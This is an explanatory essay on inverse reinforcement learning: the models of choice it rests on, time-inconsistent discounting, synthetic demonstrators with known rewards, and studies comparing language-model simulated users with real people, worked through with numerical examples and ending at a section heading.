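# Synthetic and human demonstrations in inverse reinforcement learning, and whether the recovered rewards hold for people

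## Inferring what someone wants from what they do

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) methods infer what a chooser wants from a record of what the chooser does. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer writes down a reward, a number for how good each step is, and a computer searches by trial and error for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. In IRL, the researcher starts with the behaviour and looks for a reward that would explain it.

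Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced inverse reinforcement learning in 2000. It is appealing partly because rewards are hard to write by hand. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) borrows an example from earlier work. Almost anyone can show how to clean a table or scramble an egg properly, but nobody has a ready formula for the result. The largest published real-world use that Rawat and Rust know of is in Google Maps, where a team fitted a reward with 360 million parameters to 110 million recorded trips. Using that reward to recommend routes improved global route quality by 16 to 24%.

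Researchers call recorded behaviour of this kind demonstrations. They can come from people, whose wants nobody can observe directly, or from a program whose designer gave it a reward. In both cases, researchers usually hope the recovered reward will hold for people, a hope that combines several different claims.

### The chooser's situation

To make the problem precise, researchers describe the chooser's situation as a Markov decision process. Gleave and Toyer (2022) list its parts in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*: the states the chooser may be in, the available actions, the probability of landing in each next state after each action, the likely starting states, a time horizon, a discount rate and a reward function, which gives a number for each step. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state and action. For a taxi driver,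 each stretch of road is a state and each turn at a junction is an action. The reward is a negative number that represents time, fuel, stress and anything else the driver would rather avoid.

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state, and a demonstration is a recorded sequence of states and actions, such as one taxi trip. The return of a trip is the sum of its rewards, each multiplied by a weight that depends on how far in the future the reward is. The discount function gives these weights. Most IRL work uses exponential discounting, in which a reward t steps away has weight γ^t for some γ between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, the weights are 1, 0.9, 0.81, 0.729 and so on. The researcher typically knows or assumes everything here except the reward function, which has to be inferred from demonstrations.

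### From reward to behaviour and back

A chooser who always took the best action would be easy to describe, but people don't behave that way, and a single odd turn by a taxi driver would contradict the description. So IRL needs a behavioural model: an assumed rule by which a reward produces behaviour, which the method then inverts. The commonest is Boltzmann rationality, under which the chooser takes better actions more often:

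P(action a in state s) ∝ exp(β · Q(s, a))

Q(s, a) is the expected discounted reward from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. The parameter β sets how strongly the agent favours actions with higher Q.

Suppose that turning left is worth 1 to a driver and turning right is worth 0. With β = 1, the two weights are e¹ ≈ 2.72 and e⁰ = 1, so the driver turns left with probability 2.72/3.72, or about 73%. The probability is 95% with β = 3 and 50% with β = 0. A researcher can also work backwards from the driver's choices. If the driver turns left 73 times in a hundred, the logarithm of the odds is ln(73/27), or roughly 1, so the researcher concludes that β times the gap in value is 1. The count doesn't determine β, the gap or the two values individually, because a gap of 2 with β = 0.5 would produce the same probabilities, and so would values of 101 and 100 with β = 1.

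Economists derived the same formula from a different assumption. In their dynamic discrete choice models, as Rawat and Rust explain, the person always takes the best option, but the choices look random because the observer can't see everything that affects them that day. Under this interpretation the 27 right turns were not mistakes, whereas under the earlier one they were.

Much of modern IRL descends from a close relative of this rule, which Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, applied to whole routes:

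P(path) = exp(θ · f(path)) / Z(θ)

Here f(path) is a list of counts, such as miles of motorway, miles of local road and number of hard left turns. The weights θ give the reward for one unit of each, and Z(θ) is the sum of the numerators over all possible paths, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Two paths with equal reward are equally likely, and one extra unit of reward makes a path e ≈ 2.72 times as likely. Ziebart and colleagues derived the formula by requiring the model's paths to contain, on average, the same counts as the drivers' paths. Many probability distributions meet this requirement, so they chose the one with the highest entropy, the most spread out, because it adds no preference beyond those needed to match the counts. The fitting procedure starts with a guess at the weights, computes the paths they imply, compares the counts with the real ones, raises the weight of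 any feature that appears more in the drivers' paths than in the model's, and repeats.

"Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning" tested its model on GPS traces from 25 Yellow Cab drivers in Pittsburgh, covering over 100,000 miles of driving in twelve weeks. On 7,403 trips held back from the fitting, the model's most likely route shared an average of 78.8% of its distance with the route the driver took. A fastest-route rule with no learned preferences managed 72.4%, and a Boltzmann model applied junction by junction managed 77.3%. The Boltzmann model did slightly worse because it divides probability at each junction rather than among whole routes. If there are three equally good routes from A to B and two share their first stretch, choosing evenly at each fork gives the separate route a probability of 50% and the other two 25% each, while the paper's model gives each route a third.

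This formula suits taxi routes because a turn reliably leads where the map shows. Gleave and Toyer point out that when outcomes are partly random, the 2008 version favours risky actions because it also counts the world's randomness as entropy. Ziebart's later maximum causal entropy method counts only the randomness in the chooser's own actions, and it had become the most popular form of IRL by the time Gleave and Toyer wrote.

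### Why some model of the chooser has to come first

Researchers cannot leave the behavioural model open and infer from the data how rational a person is. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They call whatever turns a person's reward into a policy a "planner", and show that for any policy and any reward function, some planner connects the two. The proof takes one line, because a planner can ignore the reward and output the observed behaviour.

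A woman who drinks coffee every morning may like coffee and do what she likes. She may want nothing at all and just happen to drink coffee. Or she may detest coffee and always pick the worst option. All three explanations fit every morning observed so far, and would fit a thousand more. Even an observer who could predict everything she does couldn't tell from that which explanation is right.

Armstrong and Mindermann found that preferring the simplest explanation does not solve the problem. They measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a planner and a reward together. Reversing the sign of both adds almost nothing to the program, so a coffee-hater who always chooses badly is about as simple an explanation as a coffee-lover who chooses well. Explanations in which the planner or the reward is trivial are among the shortest. This part of the argument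 is not a full proof, because it depends on what counts as a reasonable programming language, but it strongly suggests that in practice researchers have to assume something about how people choose, or about what they could want, that they cannot learn from observing behaviour. People evidently make such assumptions all the time when they judge that a friend is acting against her own interests, and they often agree with each other's judgments.

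How much harm a poor assumption does depends on what the reward is for. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) distinguishes two uses. In imitation, the aim is a machine that behaves as the demonstrator did, so any reward that reproduces the behaviour will do. Rawat and Rust give an extreme example, in which the reward for each action is the logarithm of the probability that the person takes it. Under their Boltzmann-type model, this reward fits perfectly but only restates the behaviour. In preference elicitation, the reward has to be the person's own, because it will be used to make decisions for her, such as which jobs to suggest. The theory that a coffee drinker hates coffee and always picks the worst option is harmless in imitation, but an assistant that acted on it would try to keep coffee away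 from her.

### Preferences that change as the moment comes near

Boltzmann rationality treats departures from the best choice as random, except that worse errors are rarer. But people also err in consistent directions, and the best-studied case is how they choose when to do things. In *Doing It Now or Later*, the economists O'Donoghue and Rabin imagined a choice between seven hours of an unpleasant task on 1 April and eight hours on 15 April. They supposed that virtually everyone would choose the seven hours if asked in February, but that most of us would put the task off when 1 April arrived.

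Under hyperbolic discounting, a person's preference between two delayed rewards can switch as the rewards get closer, which cannot happen under exponential discounting. Hyperbolic discounting gives a reward at delay t the weight 1/(1+kt), which falls steeply at first and then flattens out. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, use the example of 100 dollars today against 110 dollars tomorrow. With k = 1 per day, the 110 dollars is worth only 55 now, so the person takes the 100. If both payments are moved thirty days into the future, they are worth about 3.23 and 3.44, so the person prefers to wait for the larger one. The two are worth 10 each when the earlier payment is nine days away, and after that the person prefers the 100 dollars. A person whose ranking of the same options changes merely because time has passed is time-inconsistent.

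Skalse and Abate show how this affects a plan with several steps. A person can buy a gym membership (a reward of −1) or go home (0). After buying it, the person can either exercise (−16) and then enjoy the benefits (30), or go home. A reward t steps away is weighted by 1/(1+t).

| Step | Reward | Weight at the start | Worth at the start | Weight after buying | Worth after buying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
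| Buy | −1 | 1 | −1 | past | past |
| Exercise | −16 | 1/2 | −8 | 1 | −16 |
| Enjoy | 30 | 1/3 | 10 | 1/2 | 15 |
| Total | | | 1 | | −1 |

At the start, the full plan is worth 1, which is better than going home. Once the person has the membership, exercising is worth −1, so going home is better, even though the rewards have not changed. An exponential discounter would never reverse their choice this way. If the whole plan, including the price of the membership, is worth more than 0 at the start, then exercising must also be worth more than 0 when the time comes. Exponential discounting is the only kind that guarantees this in every case, a result that goes back to the economist Robert Strotz.

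Hyperbolic discounters with the same rewards and the same discount function can still act differently, depending on whether they foresee the reversal and whether they stick to their plan. A naive chooser does not foresee it, buys the membership, and goes home without exercising. A sophisticated chooser realises that the membership would be a waste of money and goes home without buying it. A resolute chooser sticks to the original plan, buys the membership, and exercises.

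Skalse and Abate combine each type with Boltzmann noise, so the earlier arithmetic still applies. With β = 1, the noisy naive chooser buys with probability 73%, because buying seems worth 1 and not buying 0, but then exercises with probability only 27%.

O'Donoghue and Rabin took from Strotz and Robert Pollak the distinction between sophisticated people, who foresee their self-control problems, and naive people, who don't. They thought that real people are partly both. People sign up for alcohol clinics and savings clubs that restrict their later choices, which they would have no reason to do if they expected to control themselves. They also keep predicting that they will have the willpower to quit smoking tomorrow.

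O'Donoghue and Rabin used a simpler alternative to the hyperbola, a curve that reduces all future rewards by the same fraction, on top of ordinary exponential discounting. In the gym example, if every future reward is halved and not discounted further, the plan is worth 6 at the start and −1 after buying, so the reversal still occurs. Skalse and Abate also allow for bounded planning, in which rewards count fully up to some horizon and not at all beyond it.

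The evidence on which discount curve fits people is mixed. Newall and Peacey (2026), in *It will be worth it, in the end*, report that many laboratory studies agree with hyperbolic discounting and many do not: choices vary from trial to trial, shift with the wording, and sometimes favour the later reward. They propose that people discount sensibly but imagine the future only up to a limited distance, and that imagining the near future in detail takes more effort. On that account, the person in the gym who goes home may not have thought as far as the 30. Their model is theoretical and still needs testing, but a researcher who adopts it would explain the same gym records by limited foresight rather than hyperbolic discounting.

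### What it would mean for a reward to transfer to people

The weakest claim about a recovered reward is that it predicts a person's new choices in situations like those demonstrated. Ziebart and colleagues tested this on held-out taxi trips over the same Pittsburgh roads. A policy that only copied the demonstrations might do equally well on such a test.

A stronger claim is that the reward still predicts choices when circumstances change. The usual argument for learning a reward is that it can in principle carry over to a new environment, whereas a copied policy is tied to the one it came from (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026, *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*). Economists rely on the same hope. Rawat and Rust describe a study in which researchers estimated what Danish car owners want and then computed what they would do at new-car tax rates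 the country had never tried. But rewards that fit the old behaviour equally well can predict different behaviour in the new setting. If a commuter always walks down the same street to work, a reward for being at work and a reward for each step along that street may fit her behaviour equally well until the council closes the street.

For preference elicitation, the inferred reward must match what the person wants, and good prediction does not establish that it does. Evans and colleagues mention a man who smokes every day, wishes to quit and regrets each cigarette. A model that gives smoking a high reward will predict his behavior very well but be wrong about what he values. Correct rewards can also lead to wrong predictions. A researcher who knows the true rewards for the gym but assumes an exponential discount of γ = 0.9 would value the full plan at 8.9 and predict that the person will exercise,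 when the naive chooser actually goes home.

When preferences are time-inconsistent, knowing the correct rewards and discount function still doesn't settle whether the naive chooser wants to exercise. She wants to at the start but not an hour later. O'Donoghue and Rabin concede that comparing such a person's earlier and later interests is problematic in principle, but they mostly side with the long-run view, meaning what the person would now wish, if fully informed, about her future behaviour. Many people would agree, but this is a judgement about which moment should count, and it can't be inferred from gym records.

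When the demonstrator is a program, its designer has written down its reward, so a researcher can check the recovered reward directly. The researcher can also rerun the program in any altered setting, but the results apply to people only to the extent that people choose by the program's rule. Human demonstrations show how people actually choose, which any prediction about people has to get right, but there is no written reward for checking whether the recovered one is what the person wants.

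## Programming a synthetic demonstrator with a known reward

Researchers simulate demonstrators because they cannot control a real person's biases or know that person's reward with certainty. A test of how an IRL method handles time inconsistency, for example, would ideally compare naive and sophisticated people whose rewards are all known. But *Human irrationality* (2021) points out that experimenters cannot assign a bias to a person, and that people show a mixture of biases, some still undiscovered. Asking participants to report their own rewards doesn't help much, because the same biases may distort the reports.

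The researcher fixes a true reward, chooses a bias, writes a planner that turns the reward into choices, and adds noise to those choices. The researcher then samples demonstrations, runs IRL on them, and compares the recovered reward with the true one.

Researchers usually define the true reward on a gridworld, a board of squares on which a simulated agent moves one square at a time. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, programmed a set of such agents to test whether a program can learn an unknown bias from data. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) reran their benchmark on boards of 14 by 14 squares, seven of which carry a reward or a penalty. The agent starts in the middle and loses 0.01 in reward for each move. The layout matters because a bias towards nearby rewards shows only if a small reward lies close to the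 route to a larger one.

By choosing a bias, researchers choose the kind of mistake the IRL method has to handle. Besides naive and sophisticated hyperbolic discounters, Shah and colleagues programmed a myopic agent, which plans only a few steps ahead; an overconfident agent, which underestimates the chance that a move will go astray and so walks too close to penalties; and an underconfident agent, which makes long detours around dangers it would probably never have encountered.

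Noise can come from the environment or from the agent's own choices. The online textbook *Modeling Agents with Probabilistic Programs*, reproduced in StampyAI's *alignment data*, illustrates the difference with a hiker above a steep hill. If the ground is slippery and one move in ten goes sideways, the hiker plans for this and takes a longer path away from the edge. Boltzmann noise in her choices hardly changes the plan, because a fall is so bad that she will almost never choose it by mistake, even on the short path. If the programmer instead makes the agent pick a random move a fixed share of the time, serious errors are as common as minor ones.

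Sampling is the easy step, since a program can produce as many trips as needed. The researcher can even give the IRL method the demonstrator's whole policy, which rules out a shortage of data as the cause of a bad result. The researcher then runs IRL with the behavioural model under test, which typically lacks the demonstrator's bias. Mistakes are most likely in the planner and the final comparison.

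### One recursion, two kinds of chooser

Evans and colleagues wrote the naive and the sophisticated chooser as a single program:

C(a; s, d) ∝ exp(α · EU(s, a, d))

EU(s, a, d) = U(s, a) / (1 + kd) + E[ EU(s′, a′, d + 1) ]

C gives the probability of each action, U is the reward, and α plays the same role as β in the Boltzmann formula. The delay d is the number of steps between now and the imagined action. The symbol s′ is the next state, a′ is the action the chooser expects to take there, and E is an average over both.

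To choose a move, the program divides each reward by 1 + kd. The move itself has d = 0, so its reward counts in full. The next state has d = 1, the one after that has d = 2, and so on to the end of the trip.

The two choosers differ only in how the program draws a′. It draws a′ from C(s′, d + 1) for the naive chooser, as if her future self will weigh rewards as they look from today, and from C(s′, 0) for the sophisticated chooser, as if her future self will treat that later moment as the present. The sophisticated forecast is correct because the program resets d to 0 whenever either chooser actually moves. In both cases, the rewards on the imagined route keep their delay of d + 1, so a sophisticated chooser predicts her later actions with her later weights but judges the outcome with today's.

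Evans and colleagues illustrate this with a walk to lunch. Alice, who is naive, and Beth, who is sophisticated, start from the same place. On the textbook's version of the map, a donut shop is four moves away on a side street. A vegetarian café is seven moves away by a direct street that passes a second, identical donut shop, or nine moves away by a parallel street that avoids that shop.

Suppose a donut is worth 10 and lunch at the café is worth 28, with k = 1, no choice noise and no cost of walking. Evans and colleagues gave each restaurant one reward on arrival and another a step later, but this example uses a single reward to keep the arithmetic simple. A reward collected on the nth move has a delay of n − 1, so its weight is 1/n.

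| Moves made along the direct street | Second donut shop | Café |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10/5 = 2 | 28/7 = 4 |
| 2 | 10/3 = 3.3 | 28/5 = 5.6 |
| 3 | 10/2 = 5 | 28/4 = 7 |
| 4 (outside the shop) | 10/1 = 10 | 28/3 = 9.3 |

At the start, Alice values the café at 4 and the nearer donut shop at 10/4 = 2.5, so she sets off down the direct street. When she imagines being outside the second donut shop, she uses d = 4, which makes the donut worth 2 and the café 4, so she expects to walk past. When she gets there, d is 0, the donut is worth 10 and the café 9.3, and she goes in. She has walked to the farther of two identical donut shops, which is a poor plan whichever food she prefers.

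Using d = 0, Beth works out that she would choose a donut outside the second shop, so she values the direct street at only 2. She values the nearer donut shop at 2.5 and the parallel street at 28/9 ≈ 3.1, so she takes the parallel street. At the turning two moves later, the café by that route is worth 4 and the tempting donut 3.3, so she keeps to her plan.

The difference between Alice and Beth depends on the rewards. If the donuts are worth 10, Alice sets out for the café and then gives in to the donuts only if the café is worth between 17.5 and 30. Beth makes her detour only if the café is worth between about 23.3 and 30. Above 30, both walk straight past the donuts, and an observer could not tell either from a consistent chooser. A researcher who places rewards around a grid without calculating these ranges may easily build a time-inconsistent demonstrator whose behavior never shows the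 inconsistency.

### A case from Delft

In a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *Investigating Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Human Behavior*, Zatezalo (2023) followed the whole procedure on a small scale. The agent moves up, down, left or right on a 6-by-6 grid, and a fifth of the time it picks its move at random. Three squares hold rewards, one small, one medium and one big, and reaching any of them ends the trip. Zatezalo programmed an unbiased agent with a discount factor of 0.995, an exponential discounter with lower factors, and a naive and a sophisticated hyperbolic discounter, then ran maximum-entropy IRL on their trips.

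For the exponential discounters, the thesis reports where the trips ended before and after IRL.

| Trips | Small | Medium | Big |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased agent, γ = 0.995 | 38% | 16% | 46% |
| Exponential discounter, γ = 0.9 | 18% | 73% | 9% |
| Generated from the recovered rewards, average over γ | 24.3% | 75.7% | none unless γ > 0.95 |

Every agent had the same programmed reward, which was highest on the big square. But when the discount factor γ was below 0.6, about 97% of the demonstrator's trips ended at the medium reward. For nearly every discounting agent, the recovered behaviour no longer included the big reward, even for the agent that had reached it in 9% of its trips. An algorithm that doesn't account for how steeply an agent discounts will tend to infer that an impatient agent places little value on the big reward.

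Even before a bias is added, the agent behaves rather differently from what its reward implies. The unbiased agent is supposed to head for the biggest reward, but in its row more than half the trips end elsewhere. Random moves account for some of that. If they are equally likely to go in all four directions, 15% of moves depart from the plan, and only about a fifth of ten-move trips contain no departure.

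The hyperbolic agents raise a more basic difficulty. Zatezalo's Equation 4 gives the value of a square as:

V(s) = max over a and d of [ R(s, a) / (1 + kd) + p(s, s′, a) · V(s′) ]

Equation 4 resembles the recursion of Evans and colleagues, but its V(s′) has no delay term. Their program evaluates the next state at d + 1 and the one after at d + 2, so a reward loses weight the farther it lies from the present. Equation 4 discounts only the reward on the current square, then adds the next square's value without increasing the delay.

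None of the following readings of the printed equation produces an agent that changes its mind. Taken literally, the equation also maximizes over d, and the best d for any positive reward is 0, which removes the discount. If d is instead a fixed number, every reward shrinks by the same factor and the ranking of routes doesn't change. The probability p could introduce some discounting because it multiplies the next square's value at every step, but a constant factor per step is just exponential discounting.

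Zatezalo's code probably differed from the printed equation. The text sets d = 0 for the sophisticated agent, which removes k from the formula, yet that agent's results changed with k. The thesis doesn't explain the discrepancy, so it is hard to say how the agent that produced the demonstrations made its choices.

This mistake is easy to make. The documentation of PyLCM, an economics software package, warns about a similar one with the simpler discount curve, which cuts every future reward by the same fraction. The program must apply that cut only once to each future reward. With a cut of one half and no other discounting, the weights should be 1, 0.5, 0.5 and so on. If the program applies the cut again at each step, the weights become 1, 0.5, 0.25 and so on, which is an exponential curve. In the gym example, the faulty weights make the plan worth −1.5 at the start instead of 6, so the person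 never buys the membership and has no plan to abandon.

Zatezalo concedes in the thesis that the naive and sophisticated agents may not reproduce time inconsistency perfectly, and that there was no time to adapt the original program fully or to collect data from people. Zatezalo also proposes adding walls to the grid. That would help a good deal, because an open 6 by 6 grid has 252 equally short routes from one corner to the opposite one. A sophisticated agent could often avoid a temptation without taking a longer route, and its path would look like any other.

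### Similar trips and similar rewards

Zatezalo scored the reward recovered from each biased agent by comparing trips generated from it with trips generated from the reward recovered from the unbiased agent. Two points counted as close if 1/(1 + distance) was above 0.3, and the score was the percentage of close points, averaged over ten runs. The sophisticated agent scored 42.6% at k = 0.02 and 30.6% at k = 0.2. The naive agent scored 39% at k = 0.02 and 24.7% at k = 0.1. The exponential discounters scored between 20.7% and 44.7%.

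The threshold is generous. If distance is measured in squares, anything less than 2.33 squares away counts as close, which for a square near the middle includes 21 of the board's 36 squares. There is also no score comparing two batches of trips from the unbiased agent's own recovered reward, so a reader can't tell how far 42.6% is below the achievable maximum.

Zatezalo concludes that IRL does slightly better with hyperbolic than with exponential discounting, but the two types of agent differ in how strongly they discount as well as in the shape of the discounting. A reward ten steps away keeps 83% of its value under hyperbolic discounting with k = 0.02, but 35% under exponential discounting with γ = 0.9. With k = 0.2 it keeps 33%, which makes for a fairer comparison with γ = 0.9, and at those settings the exponential agent scores higher, 44.7% against 30.6%.

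Even a well-calibrated score of this kind would compare behaviour rather than rewards. In the lunch example, Alice and Beth take exactly the same trips whether a café is worth 24 or 29, so comparing trips can miss a large error in the reward. They take different trips when the café is worth 29.9 than when it is worth 30.1, because even a tiny error can change where a trip ends.

In *Investigating the Extent to which Inverse Reinforcement Learning can Learn Rewards*, a companion thesis from Delft, Perdikis (2023) programmed a demonstrator to cross a 5 by 5 grid from corner to corner, generated 200 trips at each noise level, and repeated every experiment 100 times. In one condition, the demonstrator took a random action with some probability at each step. When that probability was 0.8, the recovered reward was off by about 120%, but it still led to the goal in 83 of the 100 repetitions. In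 another condition, Perdikis distorted the policy itself, so that the same squares had the same wrong probabilities in all 200 trips. The average error in the recovered reward then never exceeded about 35%, but some of the rewards failed to lead to the goal even at the mildest distortion. Scattered errors presumably average out over 200 trips, but errors that recur in the same squares look like preferences.

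Both theses compare their results with the reward recovered from an unbiased agent, although the programmed reward was available. The benchmark of Shah and colleagues finds the best plan for the recovered reward, scores that plan by the programmed reward, and reports the score as a percentage of the best possible. Suppose IRL returned 10 for donuts and 25 for the café. The best plan would still go to the café and score 100%. If IRL returned 10 and 5, the plan would go to the nearer donut shop and score 42% with γ = 0.95. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) instead measures how far the recovered reward's parameters are from the programmed ones.

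The percentage is the more useful figure for someone who wants a machine to act on the recovered reward in the same world. It doesn't show how well the reward would work in a different world, where the gap between 25 and 28 might start to matter. It also reflects a defensible choice, made by the researcher rather than Alice, about how to judge the plans of time-inconsistent people. Scoring a plan with γ = 0.95 applies exponential discounting to Alice's lunch and ignores how good the donut looked from the pavement outside.

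### Checks before running any IRL

A researcher can catch most planner errors without IRL, by testing the demonstrator in situations where the right behaviour is known in advance.

The simplest check is to look for a preference reversal. Evans and colleagues use a choice between $70 on day 7 and $80 on day 8. On day 0, a hyperbolic discounter prefers the $80 whatever k is. On day 7, she switches to the $70 only if k is greater than 1/7, or about 0.14. Most of the values Zatezalo tried, which ranged from 0.02 to 0.2, would produce no reversal here, though other sums would change the threshold.

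On a grid, the same check requires recording two actions for each square, the one the agent expects at the start to take there and the one it takes on arrival. These must differ somewhere for a naive agent, but agree everywhere, apart from noise, for sophisticated and exponential agents. The usual policy diagram, with one arrow per square, shows only the action on arrival, so readers cannot see a reversal in it.

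The lunch map then separates naive from sophisticated agents, and a researcher can test the difference further by closing the parallel street. Beth can no longer avoid the temptation, so she should go to the nearer donut shop instead of the café. Alice's trip should not change.

Commitment is another good test because an exponential discounter gains nothing by restricting her own later choices, as a lecture on MIT OpenCourseWare explains. With the parallel street open, Beth should accept a loss of up to 0.9 at the start to have the second donut shop closed, because the direct street is worth 4 to her and the detour 3.1. Alice should accept no loss, since she already expects to walk past the shop.

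In the textbook that StampyAI reproduces, an agent has nine chances to do a piece of work before a deadline. The work has a utility of -1, and the reward comes a step later and shrinks by 0.1 for every day of delay. With a reward of 4, k = 2 and no noise, a naive agent plans each day to do the work tomorrow and ends up doing it on the last possible day. A sophisticated agent predicts that if it waits past the second day, it will wait until the fifth, so it does the work on the second.

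| Situation | Exponential | Naive | Sophisticated |
|---|---|---|---|
| $70 on day 7 or $80 on day 8 (k above 1/7) | Same answer on both days | $80, then $70 | $80, then $70 |
| Lunch map | Straight to the café | Sets out for the café, eats a donut | Takes the parallel street |
| Lunch map, parallel street closed | Straight to the café | Sets out for the café, eats a donut | Goes to the nearer donut shop |
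| Offer to close the second donut shop | Pays nothing | Pays nothing | Pays up to 0.9 |
| Task with nine chances | Works on day 1 | Works on day 9 | Works on day 2 |

The exponential column assumes a γ of about 0.9. A demonstrator that fails a row may have an error in its planner, or its rewards may lie outside the range in which the bias appears. Either way, IRL results from it provide little evidence about time inconsistency. These checks work best with the noise turned off, because noise will sometimes lead an exponential agent into a donut shop too.

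### Only the biases written into it

Besides providing a known reward and unlimited data, a demonstrator that passes these checks lets the researcher change one bias while everything else stays the same, which is impossible with human volunteers. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* does this with demonstrators that underestimate how often their moves don't go as intended. It increases this bias gradually and plots the error in the recovered reward against it.

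Isolating one bias at a time also shows which remedies work for which bias. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) compares three ways of inferring rewards from simulated people. The first assumes a Boltzmann chooser with β = 1, the second assumes the same kind of chooser but estimates β first, and the third, the "Oracle", uses the exact model of the bias that generated the data. Estimating β improved the results for myopic demonstrators but not for optimistic ones. With real data of uncertain origin, these two results would have been averaged together.

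The Oracle also shows that this kind of testing is circular. It uses the same rule that produced the behaviour, and nobody has that rule for a human being. If a researcher generates trips with the Evans recursion and then fits the same recursion to them, success is useful because it shows that the code is correct and that the trips contain enough information to determine the reward. It doesn't show that people discount hyperbolically, since the result would be the same if nobody did.

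Both Delft theses used one model to produce the data and another to interpret it. This is a harder test, and it shows how much damage a particular wrong assumption causes. But it can only include errors that someone thought to program. If Newall and Peacey are right that limited foresight explains why people skip the gym, a demonstrator programmed to discount hyperbolically will never reveal it, however much data it produces. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that human biases may be completely different from the ones they programmed into their agents.

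How often a bias appears in synthetic data doesn't show how often it appears in people. Alice, a simulated walker, gives in on every trip because the programmer put the donut shop on the direct street and made the café worth 28. Evans and colleagues looked for evidence outside their own model by asking people to explain the same trips, but this tests how people interpret choices generated by a program.

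## Using language models as stand-ins for people

Researchers can ask a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, to choose as a person would, rather than write a program to simulate those choices. They describe a person and a situation, ask for a choice, and repeat the request many times. The answers vary because the model draws each word at random from a set of likely ones. Researchers can also train a model further on records of people's choices.

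To use a language model as a stand-in, researchers don't need to know the rule by which people choose. Alice discounts hyperbolically because someone programmed her to, whereas a language model has learned from a great deal of human writing about temptation and might reproduce biases that nobody thought to program. The drawback is that no designer has set the model's reward. A prompt can state that lunch at the café is worth 28, but the model's choices need not follow from that, so researchers can't check a recovered reward against that number and must instead test whether the model chooses as people do.

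### Simulated customers with assigned goals

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compares 451 people with 31 language models in the role of a customer. The study used τ-bench, a standard test of AI customer-service agents. In each of its 165 tasks, a customer contacts an airline or a shop, for example to change a flight, and the agent tries to deal with the request. A language model normally plays the customer. In this study, three separate groups of people also played the part, each covering the same tasks, and the agent was the same throughout.

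The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with human customers. It succeeded more often with most of the general-purpose simulators, in up to 77.8% of tasks, because they were easier to serve. A person might open by saying she needed help with a return, while a simulated customer often gave a full name, an email address and an order number straight away. About 29% of the human customers' messages were short, compared with 1% of those from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. GPT-4o was polite in 49% of its messages, and people were polite in 15% of theirs. People also complained more when something went wrong, while simulators tended to suggest another approach.

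Zhou and colleagues combined six measures into a score from 0 to 100. Four cover behaviour, one covers how often the agent succeeds, and one covers the customer's ratings afterwards. The human groups scored 92.7 when compared with each other, and the best simulator scored 76.0. Each behaviour's score is twice the smaller rate divided by the sum of the two rates, so short-message rates of 1% and 29% would score about 7 out of 100. Because these scores compare average rates, a simulator could score well on politeness even if all its customers were equally polite.

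More capable models were not reliably better simulators, except among OpenAI's models. Four models trained specifically to imitate users or sound human also fell well short of people. In a small trial on 50 tasks, a prompt based on the study's findings made some habits more human but lowered the overall score from 70.9 to 64.6.

### Customers who are free to leave

The experimenter assigned the people in that study their goals. Chen (2026) objects in *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* that someone told to book a flight never really decides whether to book one. Chen studied 2,790 conversations between an AI sales agent and real customers of a Chinese matchmaking service, mostly parents looking for a match for an adult child. The customer paid in 793 of them.

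At several points in a conversation, Chen gave a language model the real exchange so far and a profile of the customer, and asked it to write the customer's next message. A second model then rated both the real and the simulated message from 0 (resisting) to 4 (deciding to buy). In the main test of 374 conversations, the simulated customers showed more interest than the real ones.

| Stage of the message | Real | Simulated |
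|---|---|---|
| Eventual non-buyers: resisting | 25.1% | 13.5% |
| Eventual non-buyers: considering | 21.9% | 40.1% |
| Eventual non-buyers: deciding | 4.3% | 4.3% |
| Eventual buyers: resisting | 16.0% | 13.6% |
| Eventual buyers: considering | 33.7% | 46.6% |

The simulated customers showed more interest in buying than the real ones did. After a sales pitch, 75% of simulated customers were considering the purchase, compared with 45% of real ones. On average, the simulated messages were 0.40 of a stage too high for people who never bought and 0.09 too high for people who did. In one case, the real parent wrote "Busy", while the simulated parent asked about the price.

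Chen then told the model that it could be uninterested or impatient. The average error almost disappeared, but the gap between the two groups only fell from 0.30 to 0.29, because the model was now too resistant when it played eventual buyers. Chen concludes that prompting cannot solve the problem.

That conclusion probably rests on too strict a standard. Suppose that at some point in the conversation, half the customers are at stage 3 and will buy, half are at stage 1 and won't, and their messages so far are indistinguishable. A perfect simulator would produce each kind of message half the time. By Chen's measure, it would still be one stage too high for the non-buyers and one too low for the buyers. The instructed simulator's errors had this pattern, at 0.10 too high for non-buyers and 0.19 too low for buyers. Because 72% of the real customers did not buy, the weighted average error is about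 0.02. The instruction may therefore have worked better than Chen thinks, though the simulator could match the average stage and still get the spread wrong.

At least one newer model errs towards disagreement rather than agreement. In *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, Huang (2026) used real chatbot conversations in which the assistant had either challenged or endorsed something the user believed. Real users who replied pushed back after 20.5% of challenges and 8.2% of endorsements. A simulator from OpenAI's GPT-6 series pushed back after 27.1% of each, responding mainly to whether the assistant was right. In one conversation, the user argued that nothing ever falls into a black hole, and the assistant agreed. The real user repeated the argument, but the simulator, playing that user, explained why the argument was wrong.

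Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 did respond more to challenges than to endorsements, by about the same margin as real users. But they pushed back after 50% and 43% of challenges, about twice as often as people. Huang used a language model to label the reactions, as Chen did, and tested the Claude models on only 200 conversations. The results still suggest that researchers have to check each simulator separately.

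### Gambles and clicks

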